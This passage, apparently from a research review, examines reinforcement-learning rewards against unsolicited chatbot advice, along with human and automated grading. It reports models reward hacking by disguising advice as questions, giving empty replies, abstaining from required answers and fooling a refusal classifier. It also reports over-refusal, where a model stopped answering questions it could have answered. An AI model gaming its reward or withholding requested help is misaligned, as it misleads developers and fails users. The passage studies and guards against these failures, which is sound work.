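Participants ranked each imitation model above the original in only 23–25% of cases for immediate preference and 25–26% for longer-term help. They also rated the imitation models' advice more than a point more harmful on a seven-point scale. When the human reply had been a constructive challenge, most of the imitation models' replies were cynical. The check for questioning the user excluded contempt, but harsh or useless replies could still pass. The human ratings revealed a fault that this feature score did not detect, which supports keeping approval as part of the reward.

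The graders' scores for overall quality agreed with the raters' here, as both put the imitation models well below the original. A developer's choice of features can therefore affect whether feature scores and ratings diverge.

In the second study, a different group of 159 people compared the original model with three others. The researchers trained the first to imitate model-written replies whose approach was closest to a human's. They trained the second by reinforcement learning on the grader's quality ratings, and the third with both methods, one after the other. The changes in harm and bloat below are on seven-point scales, where higher scores are worse.

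| Training | Ranked above original for immediate preference | Ranked above original for longer-term help | Change in harm | Change in unnecessary bloat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of selected replies | 51.6% | 52.7% | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning on quality | 51.4% | 51.1% | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Both in turn | 49.5% | 56.3% | +0.21 | −0.02 |

The model trained with both methods questioned users in about 54% of the situations that called for it, compared with 16% for the original. Immediate preference barely changed, but raters expected the trained model to help more in the longer term, by 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). They also perceived more harm from it, so a developer would have needed to ask about longer-term help and harm as well as immediate preference to find both differences.

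The longer-term advantage is modest and comes from an exploratory analysis. Participants judged replies to strangers. They qualified by reporting experience of giving advice, although the paper's abstract calls the first group "expert raters". Their ratings of longer-term help were predictions, since nobody followed up with the people who had written the posts.

The wording of the questions would bias a test of unsolicited advice. For Longer-Term Help, raters were instructed to value realistic next steps, which favours replies that recommend something. The instructions for Immediate Preference favoured comfort. A sympathetic reply with no recommendation would therefore have an advantage on Immediate Preference and a disadvantage on Longer-Term Help. A fair test would define longer-term help without mentioning next steps.

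Unnecessary bloat is the rating in these studies closest to over-advising. People rated whether a reply was longer than it needed to be, making the advice harder to follow. In the first study, two of the three imitation models scored slightly worse than the original, by 0.20 and 0.25 points, and the third showed no clear difference. In the second study, none of the trained models clearly reduced bloat. The standard prompt asked for a short reply in a single paragraph, which limited how bloated replies could be, so the studies provide little evidence about how people react to long lists of suggestions.

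One grader's bloat scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of participants in the first study, and the other's had a correlation of 0.29. Across all five rated qualities, the graders were better at predicting which model people would prefer than at distinguishing replies from the same model, where correlations were about 0.17–0.39. This is a concern for GRPO, which relies on comparing replies from the same model.

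### Length and what people say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides stronger evidence about length. It analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of an AI reply, such as being factual or helpful, were to them. They then talked to chatbots and rated up to four models' replies to the same message from 1 to 100. The researchers used programs to measure twelve features of 29,347 replies independently of the ratings.

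Length had the strongest association with ratings. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after accounting for the other features, the model and the reply's position on the screen. Replies scored 1.93 points higher per standard deviation of lists and headings, and 2.14 points lower per standard deviation of language that refused a request or mentioned being an AI. A numbered plan for dealing with the manager would usually be longer than sympathy alone and more likely to contain a list, so it could score well even if raters didn't value its recommendations.

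The association doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake, since longer replies may contain more useful information. When participants compared two replies from the same model later in a conversation, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points. The models date from 2023 and their median reply was 57 words, whereas the advisers in the dementia simulation averaged at least 276 words per turn. People may not want those replies to be even longer.

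The twelve features also left most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The model and the reply's position alone explained 19.5% of the variation among replies to the same message, and adding the twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Such feature scores can show what raters tend to reward, but they are a poor substitute for the ratings.

Chen and colleagues matched each of the seven qualities with a feature meant to represent it, such as similarity to the user's message for helpfulness. Participants who generally cared more about a quality did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the matching feature, but they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. The mismatch may therefore arise because the features are poor measures, as well as because people don't know their own priorities well. "Recommends no action" could likewise be a poor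 measure of a quality such as "respects my judgment", even for people who sincerely value it.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But a one-standard-deviation increase in the balance of such requests lowered the weight by only 0.78 points, from an average of 5.56, so many people who ask for shorter replies may still reward longer ones. This estimate is rough because the program that searched for requests found only about a fifth of the requests for shorter replies.

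A user who writes "please stop giving me tips" might still rate replies with tips highly. The developer would have to decide whether to trust the request or the rating. A reward based only on ratings would not reflect the request.

### How close these studies come to testing unsolicited advice

None of these studies isolates unsolicited advice. Chen and colleagues have no feature for recommendations, and Cheng and colleagues varied agreement. The checklist that Chi and colleagues used mentions advice only in passing, such as when it gives "Here are three steps you can take to resolve this" as an example of a reply without warmth. A warm reply containing the same three steps could score well, and no item would record the advice.

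A sample from Kumar and colleagues shows that such a checklist can miss unwanted advice. Someone complained that their parents took a laugh at a joke as proof that their depression was cured, and added that they "just needed to vent". The original model and the model trained with both methods each hinted at what the person could tell their parents. The grader classified both replies as constructive support and gave both 6 out of 7 for honesty and accountability.

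Researchers could use existing data to compare how people judged replies with and without advice. Kumar and colleagues wrote a check for whether a reply offers a concrete next step, which is close to "recommends an action". They could apply it to the replies that people ranked, and analyze posts that asked for advice separately from those that didn't. Chi and colleagues could do the same with their 90 rated replies, which answer both venting and advice-seeking posts. These comparisons would take little work, but they would be weaker evidence than an experiment that added or removed advice, because replies with advice may also differ in other ways.

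The results so far don't show whether people would rate unrequested advice well or poorly. People preferred affirmation that made them less willing to repair a relationship, so penalizing affirmation would conflict with their preferences. Penalizing cynicism would match their preferences, since they rejected cynical advice that graders also scored poorly. Ratings of unrequested advice may also depend on whether someone wants a plan or only wants to be heard.

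## What models learn when a checkable feature is the target

A model rewarded for giving no recommendations could learn to drop unwanted advice, but it could also learn to disguise the advice or withhold it from people who asked for it. The last two would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the developer wanted to measure, or while making it worse. The closest evidence on what such a model would learn comes from experiments that trained models on other checkable features.

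### How a policy could get around a rule against advice

Suppose the policy tends to write, "You should send the report to the whole team yourself." The following are predictions about how it might respond to a penalty for recommending actions. It could switch to "Some people find it helps to send reports to the whole team," which a lenient grader might pass because it is technically a statement about other people. It could ask, "What would happen if you sent the report to the whole team yourself?" Or it could drop the advice along with everything else of value and write only "That sounds hard."

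Training can reinforce disguised advice even if only one sampled reply avoids the penalty. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a message and seven lose a point for giving advice. If the eighth disguises its advice and loses nothing, it has an advantage of 0.875, and GRPO makes replies like it more common.

People who aren't allowed to give advice use similar disguises. In *Advice-implicative interrogatives*, Butler, Potter and colleagues (2010) studied counsellors on a helpline for children and young people. The counsellors asked callers whether a course of action might be relevant to them, which implied that it was worth considering. In *Assessments, interrogatives and semi-scripted talk in managing a restriction on advising*, Moore describes a mental health information line that forbids its call takers to advise. When callers had only one way to get the treatment they wanted, the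 call takers steered them to it with assessments, questions and partly scripted talk.

A policy's switch from instructions to questions isn't necessarily a fault. Butler and colleagues argue that questions soften advice, so users might mind them less than instructions. The switch is reward hacking only if users find the questions just as unwelcome.

Format checks led T-Tech's model to write almost empty text, and other rewards can have a similar effect. In *RLVER*, where the reward was a simulated user's mood, Wang and colleagues found that models trained without a prompt to think first tended to settle on generic replies such as "I'm here for you". *PEER* (2025) reports that replies became increasingly repetitive late in training for emotional support, and it reduces the reward for replies that resemble others in the same group or earlier parts of the conversation. A rule against advice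 would not prevent these empty replies.

### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to sound like a lawyer. They gave it yes-or-no legal questions and instructed it to end each reply with its answer. The reward ignored the answer and counted three features:

reward = citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

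Each feature was measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three. The comparison of the model before and after GRPO training used 320 new questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, when the model gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
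| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model was wrong more often almost entirely because it stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but the limit on reply length may be a simpler explanation. They cut replies off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. The replies grew until they reached the limit, so the cutoff may have removed answers the model would have given. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and they trained only one model, once. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose, but that result rests on about 35 replies, and the same measure fell on a smaller test set.

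They also prove that a policy loses no reward by omitting the answer if the reward depends only on surface features and those features are the same with or without an answer. A rule against advice could even reward the omission. When someone asks "How do I get my name back on the report?", a useful answer is itself a recommendation, so leaving it out would raise the reward. The rule wouldn't encourage long replies as the legal reward did, so this problem with the cutoff probably wouldn't recur.

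### A penalty for certain words

Machine unlearning means training a model to stop revealing particular knowledge. It resembles training against advice because in both cases the developer wants to remove one kind of content while keeping the reply useful. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to withhold facts about ten famous people. When someone asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style, for example, the model was supposed to talk usefully about martial arts without revealing anything specific to him.

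They compared four rewards:

- **Listed words:** 1 if the reply contains none of a list of words and phrases linked to the person, and 0 otherwise.
- **Listed words and no refusal:** 0 if the reply contains a listed word. Otherwise, 0.4 plus up to 0.6, depending on how confident a classifier is that the reply isn't a refusal.
- **Rubric:** 0 for a refusal. A language model scores other replies from 0 to 1, giving full marks only for useful information on the wider topic that reveals nothing about the person.
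- **Refusal:** the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is a refusal.

A different language model then labelled each trained model's replies to 60 new questions about the person. The table shows the median share of replies with each label for two of the four model sizes. A reply can have more than one label.

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Useful on the wider topic | Revealed facts about the person | Refused or avoided the topic |
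|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed words | 1.5 billion | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Listed words and no refusal | 1.5 billion | 98% | 31% | 38% |
| Rubric | 1.5 billion | 99% | 3% | 61% |
| Refusal | 1.5 billion | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Listed words | 7 billion | 96% | 50% | 18% |
| Listed words and no refusal | 7 billion | 98% | 37% | 46% |
| Rubric | 7 billion | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| Refusal | 7 billion | 9% | 7% | 95% |

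With the listed-word reward, the smaller model almost always refused or avoided the topic, while the larger one kept talking and revealed facts in words that weren't on the list. A penalty for phrases such as "you should" could likewise produce a model that says almost nothing or one that rewords its advice. Training with the rubric avoided both problems. It did produce a high rate of avoidance, but partly because the "avoidance" label includes moving away from the person, which the rubric rewarded.

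Some models also exploited the refusal classifier. One model trained not to refuse answered a question about Karl Marx with a long apology about laws, ethics and its programming, which the classifier counted as a non-refusal. Another, trained to refuse, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative". Balbastre and colleagues present this answer as a way of satisfying the classifier without refusing.

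A standard unlearning benchmark didn't show these differences. For the 3-billion-parameter model, all four rewards lowered the benchmark's measure of how much the model remembered, whether the model gave useful replies or refused. Counting recommendations would have the same weakness, since a warm reply and an empty one can both contain none.

A model that gives advice in every reply may need examples of replies without advice before a reward can have any effect. Before GRPO, the researchers briefly trained the models in the table on examples of useful replies about wider topics. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter model never learned from the rubric reward, because its replies to a question nearly always earned the same reward. Allowing up to 32 replies per question instead of 8 didn't solve this problem in trials with the listed-word reward. However, the examples were close to what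 the rubric rewards, which gave the rubric reward an advantage over the others. Each result also comes from a single training run per person, on models that are now old.

### A trained format that overrode the user's request

A developer could apply the penalty only when people are venting, to protect those who ask for advice. Results from training a model on math problems suggest that the habit could still spread. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school math problems. One version learned to put its final answer in a box, and another learned to put it after four hash signs. Each version's training prompts asked for the format that the reward required.

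The researchers then tested both versions on 1,319 new problems, asking for each format. Before training, the model followed a request for hash signs 95.45% of the time. After training on boxes, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs with different random seeds, and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. In the four runs that got worse, nearly every reply without the hash signs contained a box instead. These runs also got worse with two other wordings of the request.

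The models hadn't become worse at mathematics. When a program looked for the answer anywhere in the reply, the training format made almost no difference to how well the models did on each request. A test that asked only for boxed answers would have missed the problem, because every trained model followed that request at least 99.55% of the time.

A model trained only on complaints could similarly learn to withhold advice whatever the user asks. It would then pass a test made up of complaints, but offer only sympathy to someone who wrote "Please give me three things to try." The effect isn't inevitable, even in mathematics. When Chang and colleagues trained a different model, OLMo-2, on two formats it already followed over 97% of the time, it continued to follow both. Choosing whether to give advice is also more complicated than choosing where to put a number, so the size of the effect could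 be quite different.

### How a few grading errors can become a habit

Training that includes requests for advice can still cause over-suppression if the grader misjudges some of them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how quickly this can happen with factual questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to either answer a question or reply "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5.

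The grader was another language model, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With its usual threshold it accepted many wrong answers, so the researchers raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, it rejected any answer it rated below about 98%, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama originally answered 12 of these correctly, but the grader rejected 11 of those answers. The 12 correct answers earned about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former states whose capitals it had known, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. A version trained with an answer key did so for 2%.

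To test whether the 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a strict grader's verdicts and changed only those 12. When they accepted all 12 answers, Llama refused 31% of the new questions about former states that it could have answered. It refused 85% when they rejected four and 97% when they rejected all 12. With a more lenient set of verdicts, the same change raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

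Llama had learned a broader rule than the grader applied. It refused most of the former-state questions, even when its own grader would have accepted its answer, but kept answering questions about present-day capitals. It could still produce the answers it withheld. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time.

Models trained with these graders concentrated their refusals in particular categories. The usual averages didn't reveal this problem because, overall, these models refused about as many questions they could have answered as models trained with equally strict but random rejections.

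The same thing could happen with advice. Suppose a grader wrongly treats advice as unsolicited whenever the user asks indirectly, as in "I don't know how to handle him any more". If 2% of the people who want advice ask this way and the policy stops advising them, the developer would see only a two-point drop in the percentage of people who get the advice they want, even though nobody who asks indirectly would get any.

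Isolated errors do less damage than consistent ones. When a lenient grader accepted a wrong answer, Llama usually memorised it for that question, and very little carried over to others. But scattered errors can also do harm if there are many of them. On one set of questions, the answer key rejected more than a third of the correct answers, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions.

These results come from small models giving short factual answers. Yue and Vance did not test whether such blind spots spread in open-ended conversation, and in their one attempt at a task about refusals, the graders' rejections didn't cluster by category. Their experiment also explicitly rewarded giving up. A reward against advice would create a similar incentive if a sympathetic reply reliably earned more reward than a recommendation that the grader might reject.

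### A benchmark for the cost of withholding advice

To detect over-suppression, a developer needs to know how often users who want substantive help don't get it. Ariel and Laban (2026) measure this failure, which they call goal displacement, in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. In one example, someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply tells them to take time to process the news and reach out to friends, while a useful one tells them to file for unemployment benefits today.

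Their benchmark has 230 invented messages in four groups. In 65 of them, the user's plan conflicts with a fact, such as an eligibility deadline. Another 65 combine such a conflict with emotional distress, and 65 contain neither. In the remaining 35, the user is distressed and wants only support, so these messages directly test whether a model gives unsolicited advice.

Raters score replies to practical questions with a deletion test. They imagine removing every sentence that offers only comfort and judge whether the rest still answers the question. A reply scores 0 or 1 if a solid answer remains, 2 if the remainder is thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. An average of 2 or more from two raters counts as displacement. A separate score measures how far the reply advances the user's goal. A reply whose only practical content is "consult a professional" gets 1 out of 3 on that score, except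 in emergencies where calling for help is the right answer.

The researchers tested 18 models, six of which are shown in the table. The first column covers the 130 messages in which the user's plan conflicts with a fact.

| Model | Gave comfort in place of substance | Gave solutions when the user wanted support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
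| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

A model can be good at one task and bad at the other, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini show. Gemini 2.5 Pro made neither error, so reducing unsolicited advice doesn't have to mean withholding useful advice. But the second column covers only 35 messages, so GPT-5.4's 5.7% represents two replies. Some of those messages state the user's wishes outright, such as "I just need to vent", and models might do worse when those wishes are unclear.

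A developer could run the benchmark before and after training a policy against advice. If the rate in the second column fell from 23% to 3% while the first stayed at zero, the training would have removed most of the unsolicited advice with no measured harm. If the rate in the first column rose to 12%, the policy would be failing some people who needed help. The messages that combine distress with a practical problem would be especially useful for this test, because they resemble venting. The developer could use the 65 messages with neither distress nor a conflict to detect a more general failure. Across all the models, raters found displacement in only 0.7% of replies to those messages, so even a small rise would be noticeable.

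The developer would need to check both scores. A policy that learned to send everyone to a professional might not count as displacement, because a referral isn't comfort, but it would score low on advancing the user's goal. The developer would also need human raters. Two outside raters agreed closely with the researchers on displacement (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement with two language-model graders was only 0.49.

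The benchmark covers only the first reply in a conversation, and all its messages are in English. Its raters judge each reply against the goal the researchers assigned to the message, so the benchmark measures whether the reply suits that goal, not whether a real user would welcome the advice. Ariel and Laban also warn that a low displacement rate doesn't show that the advice is correct or safe.

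### Safeguards against reward hacking

A developer can build pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user asks for advice. One prompt might be the complaint about the manager, and the other the same complaint followed by "What should I do?" The grader would penalise recommendations after the first and reward them after the second. To test the effect, the developer would compare the model's responses to both prompts before and after training, much as Chang and colleagues compared formats.

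The developer should report results separately for prompts that ask for advice and prompts that don't. Suppose the model gives advice to 98% of users who ask and 80% of those who don't, and training lowers these figures to 60% and 20%. The gap grows from 18 to 40 percentage points, which suggests that the model has become better at telling the two groups apart. But it now gives no advice to 40% of the people who ask for it. If the training pairs always use the same question, the model could also learn to look for that question and ignore less direct requests. The developer therefore needs to include many kinds of request and report results for each.

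A helpfulness term in the reward can discourage empty replies, but only if it is large enough. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their legal reward, while replies late in training averaged about 1.0. A bonus for correct answers would have to exceed about 2 to make the short answer competitive with those replies.

If the term is too large, the policy could instead learn to give advice despite the penalty, to look more helpful. A reward like the listed-word one that also discouraged refusal might avoid this. When someone is venting, a reply could earn 0 if it gives advice, however much raters like it, and otherwise 0.4 plus 0.6 times its approval score. In the earlier example about the manager, sympathy alone had an approval score of 0.6 and the empty reply had 0.1, so they would earn 0.76 and 0.46.

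However, this increases the benefit of disguising advice. Sympathy followed by advice had an approval score of 0.9. If the policy rephrased the advice as a question and the grader missed it, the reply could earn 0.94, the highest reward of all.

Paraphrase tests check for this weakness. The developer rewrites the same recommendation as an instruction, a question, a remark about what other people do and a personal anecdote, then checks whether the grader marks all of them. OpenAI's rule on prescribing solutions already covered suggestions phrased as questions, so a written rule can cover at least some indirect wordings. The developer can also reword users' requests to see whether the policy still responds to them. But these tests cover only the wordings that someone thought of, and the policy may learn others during training. Dynalize's evolving penalties could add a rule when a new indirect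 wording appears, provided that the model writing the penalties flags it as a fault.

Developers can detect when the policy has begun to exploit the training grader by also scoring its replies with a held-out grader, one they never use as the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a test in which the training grader and a stronger model from a different family both score the policy's replies to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. If the training grader's scores rise while the stronger model's fall, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training grader.

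*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found such a gap when GPT-4o-mini was the training grader. The grader's scores rose sharply, while those from a panel of reference graders rose much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With a stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the scores stayed close and the policy kept improving. A better grader can therefore reduce the problem as well as help detect it.

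Held-out graders can't reveal an error they share with the training grader. Yue and Vance found that when one of four graders from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Training on a majority vote of five graders still made the models refuse most questions they could have answered about former states. If several graders treat an indirect request for advice as venting, adding another similar grader probably won't help. The developer would need people to read a sample of each kind of message and mark whether the user was asking for advice.

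## When the grader must guess whether advice was wanted

Suppose two users write to a chatbot about their manager, "I don't know how to handle him any more." One hopes for suggestions, and the other only wants someone to listen. The chatbot replies to both, "Next time, send the report to the whole team yourself." A grader can correctly mark both replies as recommending an action, but the text doesn't show which user wanted the advice.

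Linguists can identify advice from the words alone. *Annotation Manual for the extraction, identification, and classification of advice sequences* (Põldvere, De Felice and Paradis, 2022) uses a 1992 definition, under which advice "describes, recommends or otherwise forwards a preferred course of future action".

### Permission as a substitute for wanting

Researchers who study motivational interviewing, the counselling method that GPTCoach used, record whether the counsellor had permission to give advice. This is a narrower question than whether the client wanted advice, and a reader can often find the answer in the transcript.

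In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) used one such code, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, to assess a chatbot for smokers. Under this code, advice is consistent with motivational interviewing if the counsellor received permission before giving it, and a breach if the counsellor neither asked for nor received permission.

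A related code, Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity, has a broader idea of permission. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, wrote detailed instructions for a grading model based on it. They list three ways in which permission can arise, which would look like this in a conversation about the manager:

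- The user asks for advice, as in "What would you do?"
- The chatbot asks first, as in "Would you like to hear what has worked for other people?"
- The chatbot words the advice so that the user can dismiss it, as in "This may not suit you, but you could send the report to the whole team yourself."

Permission can come before, during or after the advice, as long as the two are close together. It can last for several turns, so the counsellor doesn't have to ask before every suggestion. It may lapse if the counsellor changes the subject or starts prescribing a plan.

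Zhu and colleagues tell the grader to look back four or five turns for a request, because they say coders often miss these earlier requests. Suppose the user asks, "How do I get my name back on the report?" The chatbot asks what happened, and the user tells the story, ending with "That's the third time this year." A grader that reads only this last message will probably treat any advice that follows as unsolicited.

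Results from some old, small classifiers suggest how much earlier turns can matter. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) reports F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier finds most instances and raises few false alarms. For persuasion, the category that normally includes unpermitted advice, one classifier scored 0.61 when it read a single utterance, 0.75 when it also read the previous one, and 0.82 with the previous five. For closed questions, which a reader can recognise without context, it scored 0.90, 0.90 and 0.86 with the same three amounts of context.

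Graders also define permission differently. The grading instructions in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) require evidence that someone sought permission first. Read literally, this excludes advice that answers a user's direct question, because the counsellor had no need to ask permission. Zhu and colleagues would count the same advice as permitted. Two developers who both penalise "advice without permission" could therefore train their models to behave differently.

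Permission is also a poor guide to what the user wanted if the chatbot's own wording can count as permission. The chatbot could learn to begin every suggestion with "Feel free to ignore this" and avoid the penalty without giving any less advice. Users might find the softer wording less annoying, but those who only wanted to vent would still get a list of suggestions. To prevent this, a developer could accept permission only when it comes from the user, either as a request for advice or as a yes when the chatbot asks whether they want it.

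### Agreement about permission

Trained coders often agree about how much permitted advice a conversation contains. Jörke and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect) for GPTCoach's conversations, although absolute agreement was only 62.5%. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist coded 100 transcripts and had good to excellent agreement on most codes, but not on rare ones. The researchers instructed their models to follow motivational interviewing, and the coders found no breaches of it in the models' replies. To include breaches in the agreement test, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a directive therapist in 15 of the transcripts.

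Agreement was much worse in a weight-loss programme in London. *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* reports an intraclass correlation between two raters of 0.86 for how often advisers gave information, but 0.37 for how often advisers broke the method's principles. One rater found an average of 8.2 breaches per consultation and the other found 4.8. These breaches include more than advice given without permission. The 95% interval for the 0.37 runs from −0.52 to 0.74, so the true agreement could be poor or fairly good.

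These correlations compare totals for whole conversations, but a reward needs a mark for each reply. Two coders could each find three instances of unpermitted advice in a conversation without choosing any of the same sentences. Their totals would match, but a policy would get different rewards depending on whose marks were used to train it.

Ali and colleagues compared labels for individual utterances. Two clinicians and two other team members labelled ten transcripts containing 580 chatbot utterances. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o, which read up to five earlier turns, agreed with the two clinicians at 0.63 and 0.58.

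But we can learn little about permission from these figures, because the researchers combined unpermitted advice with confrontations, orders and warnings. The chatbot also followed the method in 98% of its utterances across the study. At that rate, only about 12 of the 580 would be breaches, and the coders could have disagreed about every one and still had substantial agreement overall.

Automatic graders may also agree with each other more than people do. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with two years of counselling training scored 96 items for how well a counsellor kept pursuing the goal of the conversation. The coders' average agreement was 0.13, while two automatic graders agreed with each other at 0.73. One of those graders agreed with the coders' consensus at only 0.38. Judging whether a counsellor had permission to give advice is a different task, but these results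 are another reason not to treat agreement between graders as proof that either is right.

### What a user's words reveal

Chi and colleagues looked for differences in how people write when they vent and when they seek advice. They collected 178,858 posts from 14,040 Reddit users who had posted in both venting and advice communities. They compared each person's venting posts with that person's advice-seeking posts, so that differences between generally gloomy and generally cheerful writers wouldn't distort the results.

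| Kind of language | More common in | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings and distress | Venting | 0.56–0.82 |
| All-or-nothing words | Venting | 0.66 |
| Emotional arousal | Venting | 0.25 |
| Positive tone | Advice-seeking | 0.33 |
| Concern for other people | Advice-seeking | 0.41 |
| Tentative words | Advice-seeking | 0.34 |
| Words about thinking and reasoning | Advice-seeking | 0.32 |

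By the usual standards of psychology, the differences in distress and all-or-nothing words are medium to large, and the others are small to medium. Even on the feature with the largest difference, 0.82, venting and advice-seeking posts overlap a lot. If scores for both kinds of post followed bell curves of equal width, a grader using only that feature to sort equal numbers of each would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that reads the whole post should do better, but Chi and colleagues don't report how accurately a model could sort them.

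Chatbots already respond to these cues to some extent. GPT-5.6 Luna's replies were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing for venting posts than for advice-seeking ones, even though the researchers left out posts containing words such as "vent" and "advice". The researchers didn't measure whether Luna also gave less advice in response to venting posts.

The forum someone chooses is only a proxy for what they want. A person might post in a venting community because its members are kinder, and still hope for ideas. Another might ask "What should I do?" in an advice community when they mainly want strangers to agree that their manager is awful. A grader trained to tell the forums apart would learn how people write in each one, not necessarily who would welcome a suggestion.

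Treating distress as a sign that advice is unwanted is especially risky, because someone who is venting may sound just like someone who urgently needs practical help, such as the person with two months of savings in Ariel and Laban's benchmark.

### What models assume about users

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) prompted language models to state what users wanted. In one version, the model reads a message and gives the three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. In another, it scores the user from 0 to 1 on each of a fixed list of aims, such as seeking emotional support or seeking "knowledge, advice, or problem-solving help".

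The researchers used three sets of messages about personal problems and conflicts, including Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of these users. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though those writers had asked for a judgement.

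These assumptions seem to affect how the models reply. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to each assumption. Strengthening or weakening those patterns changed how sycophantic the replies were. Most assumptions had the expected effect, but the one about seeking objectivity had the opposite. The researchers didn't test whether changing an assumption also changes how much advice the model gives.

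If a grader makes the same assumptions, it could mark advice as unwanted when the user would have welcomed it. The error could be even larger for chatbots than for human conversations if the grader relies on the norms of human conversation. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found that people expect more objective and informative answers to the same question from an AI than from another person. Someone who complains about a manager to a friend may want sympathy, but may want a plan when typing the same complaint into a chatbot.

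It is hard to know how often the assumptions are wrong. Annotators picked the best of three descriptions guessed by a model and rated its accuracy, and the ones they picked from GPT-4o averaged 4.3 out of 5. But the annotators hadn't written the messages, so they could judge only whether a guess was plausible. The models are also old now, and newer ones may make different assumptions.

### How the wording of a rule changes the verdict

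Even when the conversation shows what the user asked for, graders can apply the same rule differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested this with 12 rules for conversations in which a counsellor supports a client. They wrote each rule in four ways. For example, one rule requires the counsellor to ask about the client's situation before giving any advice:

- The affirmative version states the requirement directly.
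- The negated version says that the counsellor does not give advice without having asked such a question.
- The conditional version applies the requirement if the client has not asked for advice.
- The exception version states the requirement, then says that it does not apply if the client has asked for advice.

The affirmative and negated versions mean the same thing, as do the conditional and exception versions. A grader that gives different verdicts for two equivalent versions must be wrong about at least one of them. Six fairly cheap models applied every version, in Korean and in English, to 60 translated conversations and 144 short invented ones. Their verdicts differed between equivalent versions in 11–15% of cases.

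In one of these errors, a rule required the counsellor to end the conversation with a summary, and the counsellor did. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the summary but marked the Korean negated version of the rule as violated. A developer who read only the grader's explanation would have seen nothing wrong with its account of the conversation.

A rule against unsolicited advice needs a condition or an exception, because it depends on whether the user asked. The graders applied such rules less consistently than affirmative ones. With English rules and the short invented conversations, which were in Korean, agreement between models from different companies was 0.89 for the affirmative versions and 0.73 for both the conditional and the exception versions. The pattern was similar with Korean rules, and agreement was lowest for negated Korean rules, at 0.51.

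A developer could avoid some of this by asking the grader two affirmative questions, "Does the user ask for advice?" and "Does the reply recommend an action?", and having a program combine the answers. Han and Kim recommend affirmative wording where possible, though they didn't test splitting a rule this way.

A bigger problem arises when the client only hints at what they want. In 36 of the invented conversations, a literal reading of the client's words gives one verdict, and the meaning that the rule's writer intended gives another. "I don't know how to handle him any more" would be a similar case, since it isn't literally a request. The graders split widely:

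| Grader | Changed verdict between equivalent English rules | Followed the literal reading, English rules | Followed the literal reading, Korean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.6% | 65% | 78% |
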